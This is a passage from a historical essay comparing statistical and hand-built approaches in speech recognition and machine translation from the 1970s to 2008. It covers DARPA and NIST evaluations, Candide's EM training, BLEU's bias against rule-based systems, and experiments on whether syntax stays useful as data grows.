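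Bahl and colleagues attributed both its accuracy and its ease of training largely to hidden Markov models. The most direct evidence for this comes from a retrospective slide by Jelinek, which KubeDojo cites. It gives the accuracy of an IBM recogniser in three versions:

| How the system represented words | Who or what set the probabilities | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Phonetic pronunciations | Experts | 35% |
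| Phonetic pronunciations | Estimation from recordings | 75% |
| Ordinary spelling | Estimation from recordings | 43% |

Estimating the probabilities from recordings gained 40 percentage points (first two rows), and using phonetic pronunciations gained 32 (last two rows). The slide does not describe the test, so the exact figures deserve little weight, but the pattern shows that experts knew which sounds a word contains even though they guessed poorly how often a sound varies. Jelinek used these figures to show the power of data, but they also show a large benefit from one kind of hand-built structure.

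IBM did not consider this benefit permanent. The 1988 paper describes an automatic technique for building the word models, which reduced the need for such expertise.

Progress depended on the available computing power. Tangora needed special array processors to keep up with a speaker, and according to KubeDojo, IBM's continuous-speech system of 1983 took many seconds of computing for each second of speech. Jim and Janet Baker, who later founded Dragon Systems, had the same problem with the desktop computers of the day. According to Huang and colleagues, their company took 15 years to develop its dictation product NaturallySpeaking, and its work stood out for simpler algorithms that made better use of computing power, rather than for lower error rates. Faster machines made the product possible, but at every stage the engineers had to find methods that would run on the machines they had.

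### Rules and statistics in DARPA's second programme

ARPA did not renew its speech programme after 1976, and for about ten years the US government funded little work on recognition. When DARPA resumed funding in the mid-1980s, it paid for both approaches at once. According to DARPA's workshop records, Commander Allen Sears managed the programme in 1986 and 1987, before Charles Wayne took over.

A team of seven at Carnegie Mellon was building a program to identify speech sounds the way an expert reads a spectrogram. According to the 1986 proceedings, they printed a picture of every place where the program thought it had found a particular sound, such as "t", and sorted the pictures into piles such as "aspirated t", "cluster t" and "short t". They looked for features that distinguished the piles, wrote programs to measure those features, and drew boundaries between the categories on a screen.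 Then they tested the result on new speech, looked at pictures of the mistakes and started again. The team thought the great advantage of this method was that they could see why each mistake had happened and correct it. The expectation-maximisation procedure at IBM did the equivalent work without human inspection, but it gave researchers no explanation of its mistakes.

Another part of the same recogniser searched for words. DARPA's *Speech Recognition* (1987) describes a lexicon that a program generated with more than 150 pronunciation rules. One rule allowed "Columbia" to have either three or four syllables. The system also set a permitted range of lengths for each sound, such as 3 to 30 milliseconds for a "b" and 50 to 250 for an "s", and penalised words whose sounds fell outside it. It searched the lexicon with a modified form of HARPY's beam search. HARPY therefore has descendants on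 both sides of the dispute, and placing it in a single line that leads to SPHINX is partly hindsight.

Elsewhere in the programme, BBN had switched to a statistical recogniser, BYBLOS, which it presented at the 1987 workshop, eleven years after HWIM. MIT's Lincoln Laboratory was using hidden Markov models to recognise speech under stress and in noise.

DARPA at first planned to assemble one shared system rather than run the two approaches against each other. Sears told the 1986 workshop that cooperation was the essence of the programme and that groups should adopt whatever components worked, regardless of who had made them. Jelinek warned that researchers find it hard to accept methods invented elsewhere. The foreword to the 1987 proceedings calls a benchmark test that March a "dress rehearsal" for a demonstration in October. The regular competitions that later made the programme famous grew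 out of this effort to build a shared system.

### SPHINX

In the same period another group at Carnegie Mellon was developing SPHINX, which Huang and colleagues date to 1987. Kai-Fu Lee, Hsiao-Wuen Hon and Raj Reddy wanted it to recognise continuous speech from new speakers without first being trained on their voices. HARPY, Tangora and most other large-vocabulary recognisers needed recordings of each user.

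Lee, Hon and Reddy, in *An overview of the SPHINX speech recognition system*, write that they achieved this by adding "knowledge" to hidden Markov models. Little of it was knowledge that a linguist would recognise. The main additions were these:

- Generalised triphones. Triphones are models of sounds in context, like IBM's, and SPHINX merged those that behaved alike, so that each merged model had enough examples to learn from.
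- Separate models for the sounds in short grammatical words such as "the" and "of", which speakers tend to swallow.
- Models of how long each word lasts.
- Models of how sounds change across the boundary between two words.
- Corrective training, which adjusts the models to reduce the mistakes that the recogniser makes on its own training sentences.

Most of these are learning methods. Researchers had the idea that short grammatical words need special treatment, but everything about how those words sound was learned from recordings. The change since 1976 is especially clear at word boundaries. HARPY had hand-written rules for them, which Erman and colleagues counted among the reasons it won. SPHINX handled the same effects with models whose details came from data, so researchers still used the phonetic insight but no longer had to write out its consequences by hand.

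In 1989 Lee and colleagues reported that SPHINX recognised 96 percent of words correctly on the resource management task, which had a vocabulary of 997 words. Reddy had reported a slightly better result for HARPY, a word error rate of 3 percent on 1,011 words, but SPHINX had no recordings of its speakers to train on, and its grammar had a perplexity of 60. Without a grammar, when any word could follow any other, SPHINX's accuracy fell to 82 percent, and its errors more than quadrupled. A comparison of recognisers that ignores such restrictions can easily measure differences between the tasks rather than between the recognisers.

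Scores from different years of DARPA's tests also need careful comparison. *Improved Hidden Markov Modeling for Speaker-Independent Continuous Speech Recognition* (Huang, Alleva and colleagues, 1990) gives error rates for the June 1990 test set of 4.3 percent with a grammar that specified which pairs of words could occur, and 19.9 percent with no grammar. These rates are no better than those of 1989, although the paper reports a significant reduction in errors. The test sentences were different in 1990, so comparing the two years does not show how much SPHINX had improved. The paper attributes the reduction to measurements of how the sound changes over time, a new form of hidden Markov model, and separate models for groups of similar speakers.

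Its successor, Sphinx-II, was the most accurate system in DARPA's 1992 evaluation. Huang and colleagues attribute this largely to another improvement in the learning method, which shared parameters among many states of the model so that each parameter had more data to learn from.

### The comparison that is missing

By 1992, statistical recognisers led DARPA's tests, and BBN had moved from elaborate linguistic modules to a statistical system. Direct comparisons of statistical and rule-based recognisers on the same sentences, such as SPHINX against Carnegie Mellon's own rule-based system, are hard to find. The best candidate comes from IBM. According to the group's 1983 paper, as quoted by KubeDojo, IBM tested its statistical recogniser on the same task with which Carnegie Mellon had met ARPA's goals, but KubeDojo does not give the score. Even a large win for IBM would have needed careful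 interpretation, since it came some seven years after HARPY, on newer computers.

By the late 1980s, estimating a recogniser's numbers from recordings was very likely a better approach than setting its rules by hand, although each kind of evidence for this is incomplete. Jelinek's slide suggests that probabilities from data were far better than probabilities from experts. Tangora and SPHINX handled vocabularies and speakers that HARPY could not. People who built recognisers for a living also changed their methods, often against their own earlier convictions.

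We can conclude much less from these contests about hand-built structure as a whole. Tangora benefited from phonetic pronunciations, and SPHINX still depended on dividing words into speech sounds and on a grammar that matched the task. None of these tests varied the amount of training data, so they cannot show whether such aids become less useful as data grows. ARPA counted each system's operations in 1976, but the later evaluations did not. The 1976 contest, which HARPY won with the least computation, is the only one of the period with such figures.

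## Translation contests from 1992 to 2009

In translation, unlike in speech recognition, statistical and rule-based systems took the same test. From 1992 to 1994, DARPA (renamed ARPA in 1993) gave IBM's statistical system, Candide, the same texts as several commercial systems. Candide did well but did not win, and for some years few researchers outside IBM followed its example. But by 2009 statistical systems dominated translation research. Their learning methods had improved, and free software and more parallel text had made them easy to build. Researchers also scored translations with BLEU, which underrated rule-based systems.

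### How Candide learned word translations

IBM trained Candide mainly on the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, in which nobody had marked which French word goes with which English one. The program worked this out by expectation-maximisation, as IBM's speech recogniser did with sounds. *Model 1 EM example*, a set of teaching notes, goes through it with three pairs of German and English phrases:

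- das Haus / the house
- das Buch / the book
- ein Buch / a book

The aim is to estimate t(das|the), the probability that "the" gives rise to "das", and the same for every other pair of words. There are four German words, so each probability starts at 0.25. The first round goes like this:

1. In "das Haus", the word "das" could have come from "the" or from "house". Both are equally probable so far, so the program credits each with half an occurrence of "das". It splits every other German word in the same way.
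2. It adds up the credit. "The" has half an occurrence of "das" from the first pair and half from the second, plus half of "Haus" and half of "Buch", which makes 2 in all.
3. It divides by that total. This gives 1/2 for t(das|the), and 1/4 each for t(Haus|the) and t(Buch|the).

In the second round the shares are no longer equal. "Haus" now has a probability of 0.25 given "the" and 0.5 given "house", so "house" receives

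0.5 / (0.25 + 0.5) = 2/3

of the credit for it. Finishing the second round gives these values:

| English word | German word | Start | After round 1 | After round 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| the | das | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| the | Haus | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| house | Haus | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| house | das | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| book | Buch | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.64 |

After the first round, "das" and "Haus" are still equally probable translations of "house", because each occurred with it once. In the second round, "house" becomes the likelier source of "Haus", because "the" has occurred with "das" twice and so has less probability left for "Haus". Further rounds push the probabilities of the correct pairs towards 1.

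Counting which words occur together would fail on real text. Knight points out in *Automating Knowledge Acquisition for Machine Translation* that a common word such as the Spanish "la" appears alongside almost any English word, including "understand". Expectation-maximisation solves this because, once it matches most occurrences of "la" with "the", it gives little weight to "understand" as a translation.

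The toy example uses the simplest of the five translation models that Brown and colleagues set out in 1993. According to *The Candide System for Machine Translation* (Berger, Brown and colleagues, 1994), the second model adds the positions of words. The third adds what IBM called fertility, the number of French words that an English word produces ("not" usually produces two, "ne" and "pas"). The fourth makes position depend on the kind of word, using about 50 classes in each language found by a separate statistical procedure, and the fifth excludes impossible results such as two words in the same place. IBM trained the models in this order, starting each from the previous model's estimates. Expectation-maximisation can settle on a poor solution if it starts in the wrong place, but the first model has only one best solution, so it gives the others a safe starting point.

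Training used 2,205,733 sentence pairs and took about 3,600 processor-hours, or ten days of continuous work on fifteen IBM workstations. A further model took account of the surrounding words, so that "run" could be translated differently in "run the program" and "run the race", but it covered only the 2,000 most common English words because training it took so much computing time. A faster search would have helped little, however, since search caused only 5 percent of Candide's errors and the models caused the rest.

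Candide also kept hand-written rewriting rules like those IBM had described in 1992, and it translated names and numbers by rule. In *Candide*, DellaPietra and DellaPietra described the project's philosophy as combining statistics from parallel text with "linguistic knowledge provided by human experts". Knight was therefore wrong to say later that the system had no hand-built knowledge bases, although its core, the choice of words and their order, did come from data.

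### The first two ARPA evaluations

ARPA paid for three research systems. Candide translated from French. Pangloss, the knowledge-based system that Hovy worked on, translated from Spanish. Lingstat, built by the Bakers' speech company, Dragon Systems, translated from Japanese and combined statistics with linguistic rules.

The first evaluation, in July 1992, tried to compare systems across languages. Professional translators put *Wall Street Journal* articles into French, Spanish and Japanese, the systems translated them back into English, and readers answered multiple-choice questions about the results (White, O'Connell and Carlson, *Evaluation of Machine Translation*, 1993). The organisers soon dropped this design because a wrong answer could result from either the system's translation or the professional's. They also dropped a panel of expert translators, who were hard to recruit and had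 trouble agreeing.

From 1993, people who knew only English judged translations of texts originally written in the foreign language. To measure adequacy, the organisers cut a professional translation into fragments, and the judges marked from 1 to 5 how much of each fragment's meaning appeared in the machine's output. To measure fluency, the judges marked how well each sentence read as English, without seeing the professional translation. The organisers chose fragments of intermediate length because they thought rule-based systems might do better on whole clauses and statistical systems on short strings.

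They also applied the new marking to the 1992 output. White and O'Connell, in *Evaluation in the ARPA Machine Translation Program*, give these scores, out of 1, for the two French systems working without human help:

| Year | Candide, fluency | Systran, fluency | Candide, adequacy | Systran, adequacy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1992 | .511 | .466 | .575 | .686 |
| 1993 | .580 | .540 | .670 | .743 |

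Candide produced better English than Systran but conveyed less of the French text's meaning. This fits Candide's design, because its language model favored smooth English, and it counts against Wilks's suggestion that accuracy comes with readable output. Candide did narrow the adequacy gap from .111 to .073 in one year, even though Systran was also improving.

In 1993, novice translators who worked from Candide's drafts took 62.5 percent of the time they needed to translate without help, and their translations were about as adequate (.850 against .840). ALPAC had found no such saving in 1966, but the two results are not strictly comparable because Candide's users also had a dictionary and an editor built for the job.

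### The evaluation of January 1994

The next round was much larger. White, O'Connell and O'Mara report in *The ARPA MT Evaluation Methodologies* that 13 commercial or institutional systems took part alongside the three research systems. Each language had 20 passages, half about company mergers and half general news. The French and Spanish passages were 300 to 500 words long. Every group had to freeze its system before the test began and could not add words to its dictionary.

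Thirty judges each read 16 machine or human translations in a single day, making 769 judgements on average, and no judge saw two translations of the same passage. The third measure, comprehension, was the share of six questions about a passage that a judge could answer from the translation alone. For adequacy and fluency, the organisers converted each mark m to

(m − 1) / 4

so that a mark of 1 counted as 0 and a mark of 5 as 1. In 1993 they had simply divided by 5, which made 0.2 the lowest possible score. Candide's fluency of .580 in 1993 would have been .475 on the new scale, so the .524 in the table below is a rise and not a fall, though on different texts.

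| Source language | System | Comprehension | Fluency | Adequacy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| French | XLT (commercial) | .851 | .554 | .786 |
| French | Candide | .781 | .524 | .638 |
| French | Lowest score | .684 (Systran) | .339 (Winger) | .548 (French Assistant) |
| Spanish | SPANAM (Pan American Health Organization) | .798 | .520 | .719 |
| Spanish | Pangloss | .570 | .176 | .377 |
| Japanese | Lingstat | .509 | .114 | .147 |
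| Japanese | Best other score | below .509 | .211 (NEC) | .223 (NEC and Systran) |

XLT, from the company Socatra, beat Candide on all three measures, but only the difference in adequacy is large. The comprehension scores rest on 120 answers for each system, and if those answers were independent, chance would typically move the difference between two systems by about .05. XLT's lead of .070 over Candide is not much more than that. Candide's lead of .097 over Systran is also uncertain, particularly as Systran had won that comparison the year before by .813 to .729.

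Lingstat's scores show the risk of relying on one measure. In Japanese, the system ranked first for comprehension but last for both fluency and adequacy. Readers could apparently get the main facts from broken English that contained few of the original's details.

Later writers described IBM's result as rather better than it was. Knight wrote that Candide matched the best commercial systems, and *Statistical Machine Translation* (Al-Onaizan, Curin and colleagues, 1999) states that IBM had slightly exceeded commercial quality. Candide did beat Systran on some measures, but not XLT.

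### Years of work or choice of approach

The Spanish results show that the contest is weak evidence about which approach is better. Pangloss and SPANAM both relied on knowledge written by people, yet SPANAM scored .342 higher in adequacy, more than twice the gap between XLT and Candide. SPANAM's owners used it every day and had been extending its dictionary for years. Pangloss was a young research system, and its designers had intended a person to help it with uncertain cases, which the test's rules did not allow. Among the French systems, too, commercial products had both the best and the worst score on every measure.

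White (1995), in *Approaches to Black Box MT Evaluation*, drew a similar conclusion after another round in August 1994, which used 100 articles for each language. Candide, the oldest of the three research systems, again did about as well as the mature commercial ones, while Pangloss's new Japanese version and Lingstat's new Spanish one did poorly. White thought that if the whole series had one general result, it was that the systems with the most "training" did best. He used the word broadly, to include the years people had spent on Systran's dictionaries as well as Candide's statistical training. He asked how far, if at all, the high scores reflected a system's approach rather than the amount of knowledge it had somehow acquired. To separate the two, he proposed giving every group the same sample of texts with expert translations and seeing how much each system improved.

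White judged the approaches by how quickly each turned effort into quality, and by that standard IBM's record looks strong. After about five years of development, Candide was competing with established products, even on newspaper articles, although most of its parallel text came from parliament. IBM had also trained its models on 100 million words of English from the *Wall Street Journal* and the news agency UPI, which must have helped. Pangloss, by contrast, came nowhere near SPANAM. But the IBM group did not count the effort of the parliamentary translators, who had already produced millions of sentence pairs at public expense. As Wilks had pointed out, few other language pairs had such a record.

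### From a minority method to free software

By 1994 Peter Brown and Robert Mercer, the people best placed to develop Candide further, had left IBM for the investment firm Renaissance Technologies. Few others could take over, partly because IBM's methods had puzzled or annoyed much of the field from the start. Way's *A critique of Statistical Machine Translation* includes Pierre Isabelle's recollection of Brown's talk at a 1988 conference, where people shook their heads and grunted in disbelief, and nobody understood the mathematics well enough to object properly. The hostility had eased by the Montreal debate of 1992, but the mathematics was still unfamiliar.

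In 1999 Al-Onaizan and colleagues still called statistical translation "very much a minority approach". They thought the main obstacle was a lack of software and data. A speech researcher could add a new idea to an existing recogniser, measure the word error rate on a standard test and compare the result with earlier work. A translation researcher first had to spend most of the available time writing a translation system.

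To change this, they spent six weeks at Johns Hopkins University that summer writing a free toolkit, Egypt. Its main component, GIZA, ran the training IBM had described in 1993. Knight prepared for the workshop by writing a tutorial, *A Statistical MT Tutorial Workbook* (1999), in which he promised that anyone who spent a day on it would know "almost as much about statistical machine translation as anybody". Cheaper memory also allowed GIZA to learn translations for the entire vocabulary of its Canadian text, whereas IBM had advised replacing words that occurred only once with a single placeholder.

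Near the end of the workshop, the group built a Chinese–English system in one day. No team could have written even a small Chinese dictionary and grammar in that time, though the speed doesn't show how well the system translated. More free resources followed in the next decade, including parallel text from the European Parliament, an improved version of GIZA, and Moses, a complete translation system that anyone could modify. Way thought these tools let newcomers compete with experienced groups very quickly. He also thought it was unclear whether statistical translation led the field because it was the best method or because the tools for it existed.

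### Phrases instead of words

The method also changed. IBM's models translated one word at a time, which is awkward for expressions like "il y a" ("there is"), whose words separately mean "it there has". Candide used a hand-written rule to turn "il y a" into a single token. Phrase-based systems, which became the standard in the early 2000s, learned such units from parallel text. They used IBM's models to line up the words in each sentence pair, then stored every short run of words that lined up with a run in the other language, along with how often each pair occurred.

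A phrase here is any run of words, whether or not a grammarian would recognise it as a unit. The change therefore replaced some of Candide's hand-built structure with a better learning method. Way notes that example-based translation, which reuses pieces of stored translations, had already worked with phrases since Makoto Nagao proposed it in 1984, though statistical researchers rarely gave it credit.

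The new systems also replaced the two-factor formula with a more flexible score. For a source sentence S, a system looked for the translation T with the highest value of

λ₁h₁(T, S) + λ₂h₂(T, S) + … + λₘhₘ(T, S)

Each h measures one quality of the translation, usually as the logarithm of a probability, and each λ is the weight given to that measure. Typical measures are how often the phrases translate each other in either direction, how probable the English is, and whether the length is reasonable. If the only two measures are IBM's translation model and language model, with equal weights, the new formula ranks translations exactly as the old one did.

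The weights can change which candidate wins. Suppose one candidate scores −4 for translation and −9 for English, while another scores −6 and −6. With equal weights, the second wins by −12 to −13. If translation counts double, the first wins by −17 to −18. To find good weights, a program tried many settings on a set of sentences with known translations and kept the one whose output scored highest on a chosen measure.

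That measure was usually BLEU. Using human judges would have been impractical, because the procedure has to score thousands of translations repeatedly. BLEU's designers had mainly wanted to give developers a quick way to check whether a change had improved their own system. After 2002, researchers also used it to set the weights inside systems and to rank systems against each other.

### NIST's evaluation of 2005

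The best-known of these rankings came from the evaluations that NIST had run since 2001. In 2005 the test consisted of 100 news articles in Arabic and 100 in Chinese, each with four human translations to compare against. Some of the results that NIST (2005) published for the main track were:

| Entrant | Arabic to English, BLEU | Chinese to English, BLEU |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Google | .5131 | .3531 |
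| Information Sciences Institute (ISI) | .4657 | .3073 |
| IBM | .4646 | .2571 |
| University of Edinburgh | .3970 | .2513 |
| Systran | .1079 | .1471 |

The contest rules make it hard to credit Google's first-year victory to data, though it became a favourite example of the power of data. Entrants in the main track could train only on material that the Linguistic Data Consortium had distributed before December 2004, so Google had access to the same collection as everyone else. In a second track, which allowed any publicly available data, Google scored .5137 in Arabic and .3516 in Chinese, .0006 higher and .0015 lower than in the main track. Both differences are far too small to be meaningful. Google's lead of .0474 over ISI therefore cannot be due to data that its rivals were not allowed to use.

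Scale may still have helped in another way. The rules limited which data entrants could use but not how much of it they processed, so a group with more computers could have trained larger models on the same collection. Franz Och, who led Google's translation work, had been a researcher at the 1999 workshop. After the results came out, he wrote in *The machines do the translating* (Och, 2005) that the system learned its models automatically from parallel text, and that Google's computing infrastructure made it easy to run many experiments on "huge data sets". He gave no figures for the data or the computation. Running many experiments also lets a group test more ideas, so even if computers gave Google its lead, they may have done so partly by helping it find better methods.

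The gap between Google and Systran is much larger. How well it measures quality depends on how BLEU scores rule-based systems.

### BLEU and rule-based translation

NIST warned that no single measure captured every aspect of performance and that its evaluation was not a product test. It also wrote that BLEU generally ranked systems in the same order as human judges did. *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research* (Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn, 2006) disputed this, arguing that a higher BLEU score is neither necessary nor sufficient for a better translation and presenting two cases in which BLEU and human judges disagreed. Way cites the paper as proof that scores like BLEU are unsuitable for comparing statistical systems with rule-based ones.

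Way reproduces an example from his group's work on Arabic that shows how BLEU can score the worse translation higher. The reference was "The two sides highlighted the role of the World Trade Organization". One system produced "The two sides on the role of the World Trade Organization", which has no verb. (It also added "WTO" in brackets, which the calculation below omits.) The other produced "The two parties reaffirmed the role of the World Trade Organization", which is grammatical and has nearly the right meaning.

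| Matches with the reference | Version without a verb | Version with "reaffirmed" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single words | 10 of 11 | 9 of 11 |
| Pairs | 8 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Triples | 6 of 9 | 5 of 9 |
| Runs of four | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| BLEU | 70.2 | 63.2 |

The broken sentence scores seven points higher because it kept the word "sides". A rule-based system is especially likely to lose points this way because it takes its words from a dictionary, and they may be correct without being the ones that translators of this kind of text usually choose. A statistical system trained on similar text learns those usual choices. Its developers have often also tuned its weights to raise BLEU, the same measure the contest uses to score it.

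The best evidence comes from the 2006 Workshop on Statistical Machine Translation, where Systran competed with university and company systems. The shared training text came from the European Parliament. Part of the test came from the same source, and the rest was political commentary from a website. People judged a sample of the output for adequacy and fluency on a five-point scale, and the organisers calculated BLEU. The table gives Systran's results from the workshop's *Results* (2006). An adequacy of 0 is roughly the average of the entries, and a range of ranks means the differences were too small to determine the order.

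| Direction | Test text | Adequacy | Rank for adequacy | Rank by BLEU | Entries ranked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| French to English | Parliament | −0.08 | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| French to English | Commentary | +0.19 | 1–8 | 9 | 10 |
| German to English | Parliament | −0.05 | 3–9 | 10 | 10 |
| German to English | Commentary | +0.30 | 1–4 | 7–9 | 10 |
| English to French | Parliament | −0.01 | 2–7 | 7 | 7 |
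| English to French | Commentary | +0.50 | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| English to German | Parliament | −0.08 | 5–6 | 7 | 7 |
| English to German | Commentary | +0.47 | 1 | 1–6 | 7 |

On the parliamentary text, Systran had the lowest BLEU score in every translation direction, while the human judges put it in the middle or lower part of the field. The clearest mismatch was with the University of Valencia's entry in translation from French. Valencia had a BLEU score of 24.1 and Systran 21.4, but the judges rated Valencia's adequacy at −0.76 and Systran's at −0.08. The BLEU ranking was wrong in the same way in both German directions.

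Comparing Systran with a statistical system that the judges rated about the same gives a rough estimate of the bias. In translation from German, the University of Montreal's system had an adequacy score of −0.01, close to Systran's −0.05, but its BLEU score was 24.6 against Systran's 15.9. Similar comparisons for French, in both directions, give BLEU differences of about seven to nine points. A rule-based system could therefore score that far below a statistical one even if readers would find them equally good.

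The statistical systems showed a separate weakness on commentary. In translation into French, the Canadian National Research Council's system fell from 31.8 BLEU points on parliamentary English to 23.7 on commentary, while Systran stayed at about 25. Systran ranked first on commentary even by BLEU, and the judges preferred it by a wide margin. The statistical systems had a real advantage on parliamentary text because they had learned how parliamentarians talk, but they lost it when the text changed.

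These results cast doubt on part of the NIST ranking, but probably not on its main outcome. Systran trailed Google by about 40 points in Arabic, several times the bias visible in 2006. The comparison is inexact because NIST used other languages and four reference translations, and more references raise BLEU scores. The statistical entrants may also have trained on earlier news of the same kind as the test articles. In Chinese, where the gap was about 21 points, Systran may have been considerably closer to the leaders than its score suggests. NIST's ranking also does not adjust for the years of work behind each entry, which White had found so important in 1994.

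### Dominance without a clean victory

At the 2007 workshop most entrants used phrase-based systems. Among the others, *Evaluating Evaluation* (Koehn, 2007) lists Systran's rule-based system and two hybrids, one from the National Research Council and one from Edinburgh, in which a statistical system corrected Systran's output. The correcting system learns from pairs of rough machine English and good human English, just as other statistical systems learn from pairs of French and English. It can supply the usual wording of a particular kind of text, which Systran lacked, while Systran's rules still handle sentences unlike any in the training data.

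By this time the workshop's organisers used human judgments rather than BLEU to rank the systems. The judges were volunteers from the competing teams, most of which had built statistical systems, so any bias would probably have worked against Systran. Looking back after twenty years of statistical translation, Way still had no doubt that phrase-based systems were the leading approach in research, though by then some groups were adding syntax to them.

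A rule-based system could still be the better choice for text unlike the training data, as the judges had found in 2006. But building a good one for a new language took years of specialised work, while a research group with enough parallel text could download the tools and have a statistical system running within days. The group could then improve its translations in every language at once by improving the learning method.

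## Whether hand-built structure still helps as data grows

The contests left open whether hand-built structure loses its value as data grows, as Sutton predicts. Testing this requires experiments that vary the structure and the amount of data separately. Few exist, and their results differ. Information about parts of speech lost most of its value as text accumulated. Translation rules with grammatical categories kept their value for Chinese but never helped for Arabic.

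### A crude rule catches up with a careful one

Smoothing gives a clear example of an advantage that shrinks with data. Brants, Popat and colleagues (2007), in *Large Language Models in Machine Translation*, trained n-gram models on up to two trillion words. Careful smoothing is expensive on that scale, so they introduced a very cheap rule and named it Stupid Backoff. If a word sequence occurs in the text, its score is its relative frequency. If it does not, the program drops the earliest word, looks up the shorter sequence and multiplies by a fixed penalty, usually 0.4. For three words:

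S(w₃|w₁,w₂) = f(w₃|w₁,w₂) if the sequence occurs, otherwise 0.4 × S(w₃|w₂)

The earlier example, "Sam I do", does not appear in the three sentences about Sam. "Do" follows "I" one time in three, so the score is 0.4 × 1/3, or about 0.133, compared with 0.107 under interpolation. The new scores for all possible next words no longer add up to 1, so they are not probabilities.

Brants and colleagues compared this rule with Kneser-Ney smoothing, a much more sophisticated method that also takes into account how many different words each word follows. "Francisco", for example, is common in English text but nearly always follows "San", so it is a poor guess after any other word. As the training text grew, the crude rule approached the quality of Kneser-Ney. This makes sense because smoothing matters mainly for sequences that the text contains rarely or never, and a larger text leaves fewer of those.

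The extra text itself brought modest gains. *Statistical Machine Translation with Local Language Models* (Monz, 2011) reports that Brants and colleagues gained about 0.5 BLEU points from each doubling of the language model's training text when the text was news, but only about 0.15 when it came from the general web. Going from one billion to two trillion words takes about eleven doublings, which would add about 1.65 points at the web rate.

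More data can also change which method works best. Chen and Goodman (1999), in *An empirical study of smoothing techniques for language modeling*, found that one standard smoothing method did better on small training sets and another on large ones, so a comparison at a single size would have missed the reversal.

Since smoothing is a learning method, these results leave open whether grammar fades in the same way.

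### Phrases with gaps in them

The best test of grammar is *A Systematic Comparison of Phrase-Based, Hierarchical and Syntax-Augmented Statistical MT* (Zollmann, Venugopal and colleagues, 2008). It compares three kinds of translation system that learn from the same parallel text but differ in what they store.

A phrase-based system might store the French "ne veux pas" with the English "do not want", but that pair doesn't help it translate "ne chante pas" ("do not sing") if the training text lacks that phrase. The system then has to translate the pieces out of order, leave one untranslated, and rely on the language model to give the good result a high score.

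A hierarchical system starts with the same stored phrases. Since "veux" and "want" are also a stored pair, the program can cut them out of the longer pair and leave a gap, X:

X → ne X pas / do not X

Any phrase can now fill the gap, including one with a gap of its own.

A syntax-augmented system goes one step further and labels the gaps with grammatical categories:

VP → ne VB pas / do not VB

VB → veux / want

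Here only a verb (VB) fits the gap, and the result counts as a verb phrase (VP). Zollmann and colleagues got the labels by running a parser, a program that works out the grammar of a sentence, on the English half of the training text. Many stored phrases are not grammatical units, so they get made-up labels such as NP+V, a noun phrase followed by a verb. Every labelled rule also has an unlabelled version, so the system can ignore the grammar where it would hinder translation.

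IBM wrote its 1992 rule for "ne" and "pas" by hand. In these systems, the program learns the rule from parallel text, and people supply only the categories and the marked sentences used to train the parser. The experiment therefore tests a fairly weak kind of hand-built structure. The hierarchical system has weaker structure still, because its only built-in assumption is that phrases can contain other phrases, which is not specific to French or English.

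### What happened when the data grew

Zollmann and colleagues had 15.4 million Chinese–English sentence pairs, 9.1 million for Arabic and 207,000 for Urdu. They trained each Chinese and Arabic system under three conditions. The first used a tenth of the sentence pairs to build the translation rules, and the second used all of them. In both, the language model was trained only on the English half of the parallel text, a few hundred million words. The third condition also used all the pairs, but added language models trained on 3.7 billion words of news and on Google's counts from a trillion words of web text.

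The table gives BLEU scores, averaged over five test sets for Chinese and Arabic, with the best phrase-based result in each condition.

| Source language | Parallel text | Language model | Phrase-based | Hierarchical | Syntax-augmented | Gain from syntax |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chinese | A tenth | Small | 31.5 | 32.4 | 32.1 | +0.6 |
| Chinese | All | Small | 34.6 | 34.4 | 35.5 | +0.9 |
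| Chinese | All | Large | 37.0 | 37.8 | 38.1 | +1.1 |
| Arabic | A tenth | Small | 47.8 | 46.9 | 46.9 | −0.9 |
| Arabic | All | Small | 50.0 | 49.4 | 48.3 | −1.7 |
| Arabic | All | Large | 53.4 | 53.0 | 53.2 | −0.2 |
| Urdu | All | Small | 20.2 | 22.1 | 22.6 | +2.4 |

To see whether scale makes syntax unnecessary, one has to compare the gain from syntax at two levels of scale. Statisticians call the difference between the two gains an interaction. For Chinese with all the parallel text it is

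(38.1 − 37.0) − (35.5 − 34.6) = 1.1 − 0.9 = +0.2

This number would be negative if larger language models already captured some of what syntax contributes, zero if the two gains simply added up, and positive if syntax helped more with more data. Measuring the gain from larger language models instead gives the same result, because they added 2.4 points without syntax and 2.6 with it, a difference of 0.2.

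An interaction of 0.2 is too small to distinguish from zero. Repeating the calculation for each of the five Chinese test sets gives −1.1, 0.0, +1.0, +0.4 and +0.3. Their average has a standard error of about 0.35, so the data are consistent with either a slight fall or a slight rise in the value of syntax. They do rule out its disappearance, since syntax was still worth about a point with a trillion words of text, more than a thousand times the small model's supply.

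Ten times as much parallel text did not erode the gain either. It went from 0.6 to 0.9.

Arabic does not fit Sutton's pattern, because the syntax-augmented system never beat the phrase-based one on average, even with the least data. Zollmann and colleagues attribute the difference between the languages to word order. Translating Chinese into English requires much more long-distance movement of words than translating Arabic does, so rules for moving words could help Arabic only a little. With a small language model, the rules made Arabic translations worse, though most of that loss disappeared with larger language models.

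The grammatical labels also helped less than the gaps, which come from a learning method that uses no linguistic categories. Across the four Chinese and Urdu rows, the hierarchical system beat the phrase-based one by 0.85 points on average. Adding the labels raised the average by another 0.4 points, though it lowered the score in one row.

### How earlier comparisons flattered syntax

Phrase-based systems usually limit how far a phrase can move within a sentence, because the number of possible orders grows very fast. Earlier studies set this limit at four or seven words, while the rival hierarchical or syntax-based systems could move words ten places or more.

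Zollmann and colleagues varied the limit for Chinese, using the large language models:

| System | Average BLEU |
| --- | --- |
| Phrase-based, limit of 4 words | 34.4 |
| Phrase-based, limit of 7 words | 36.5 |
| Phrase-based, limit of 12 words | 37.0 |
| Syntax-augmented | 38.1 |

Without any syntax, changing one setting and allowing a longer search gives the phrase-based system with a limit of four 2.6 of the 3.7 points that syntax seems to add. For Urdu, the same change accounts for 2.1 of an apparent 4.5 points.

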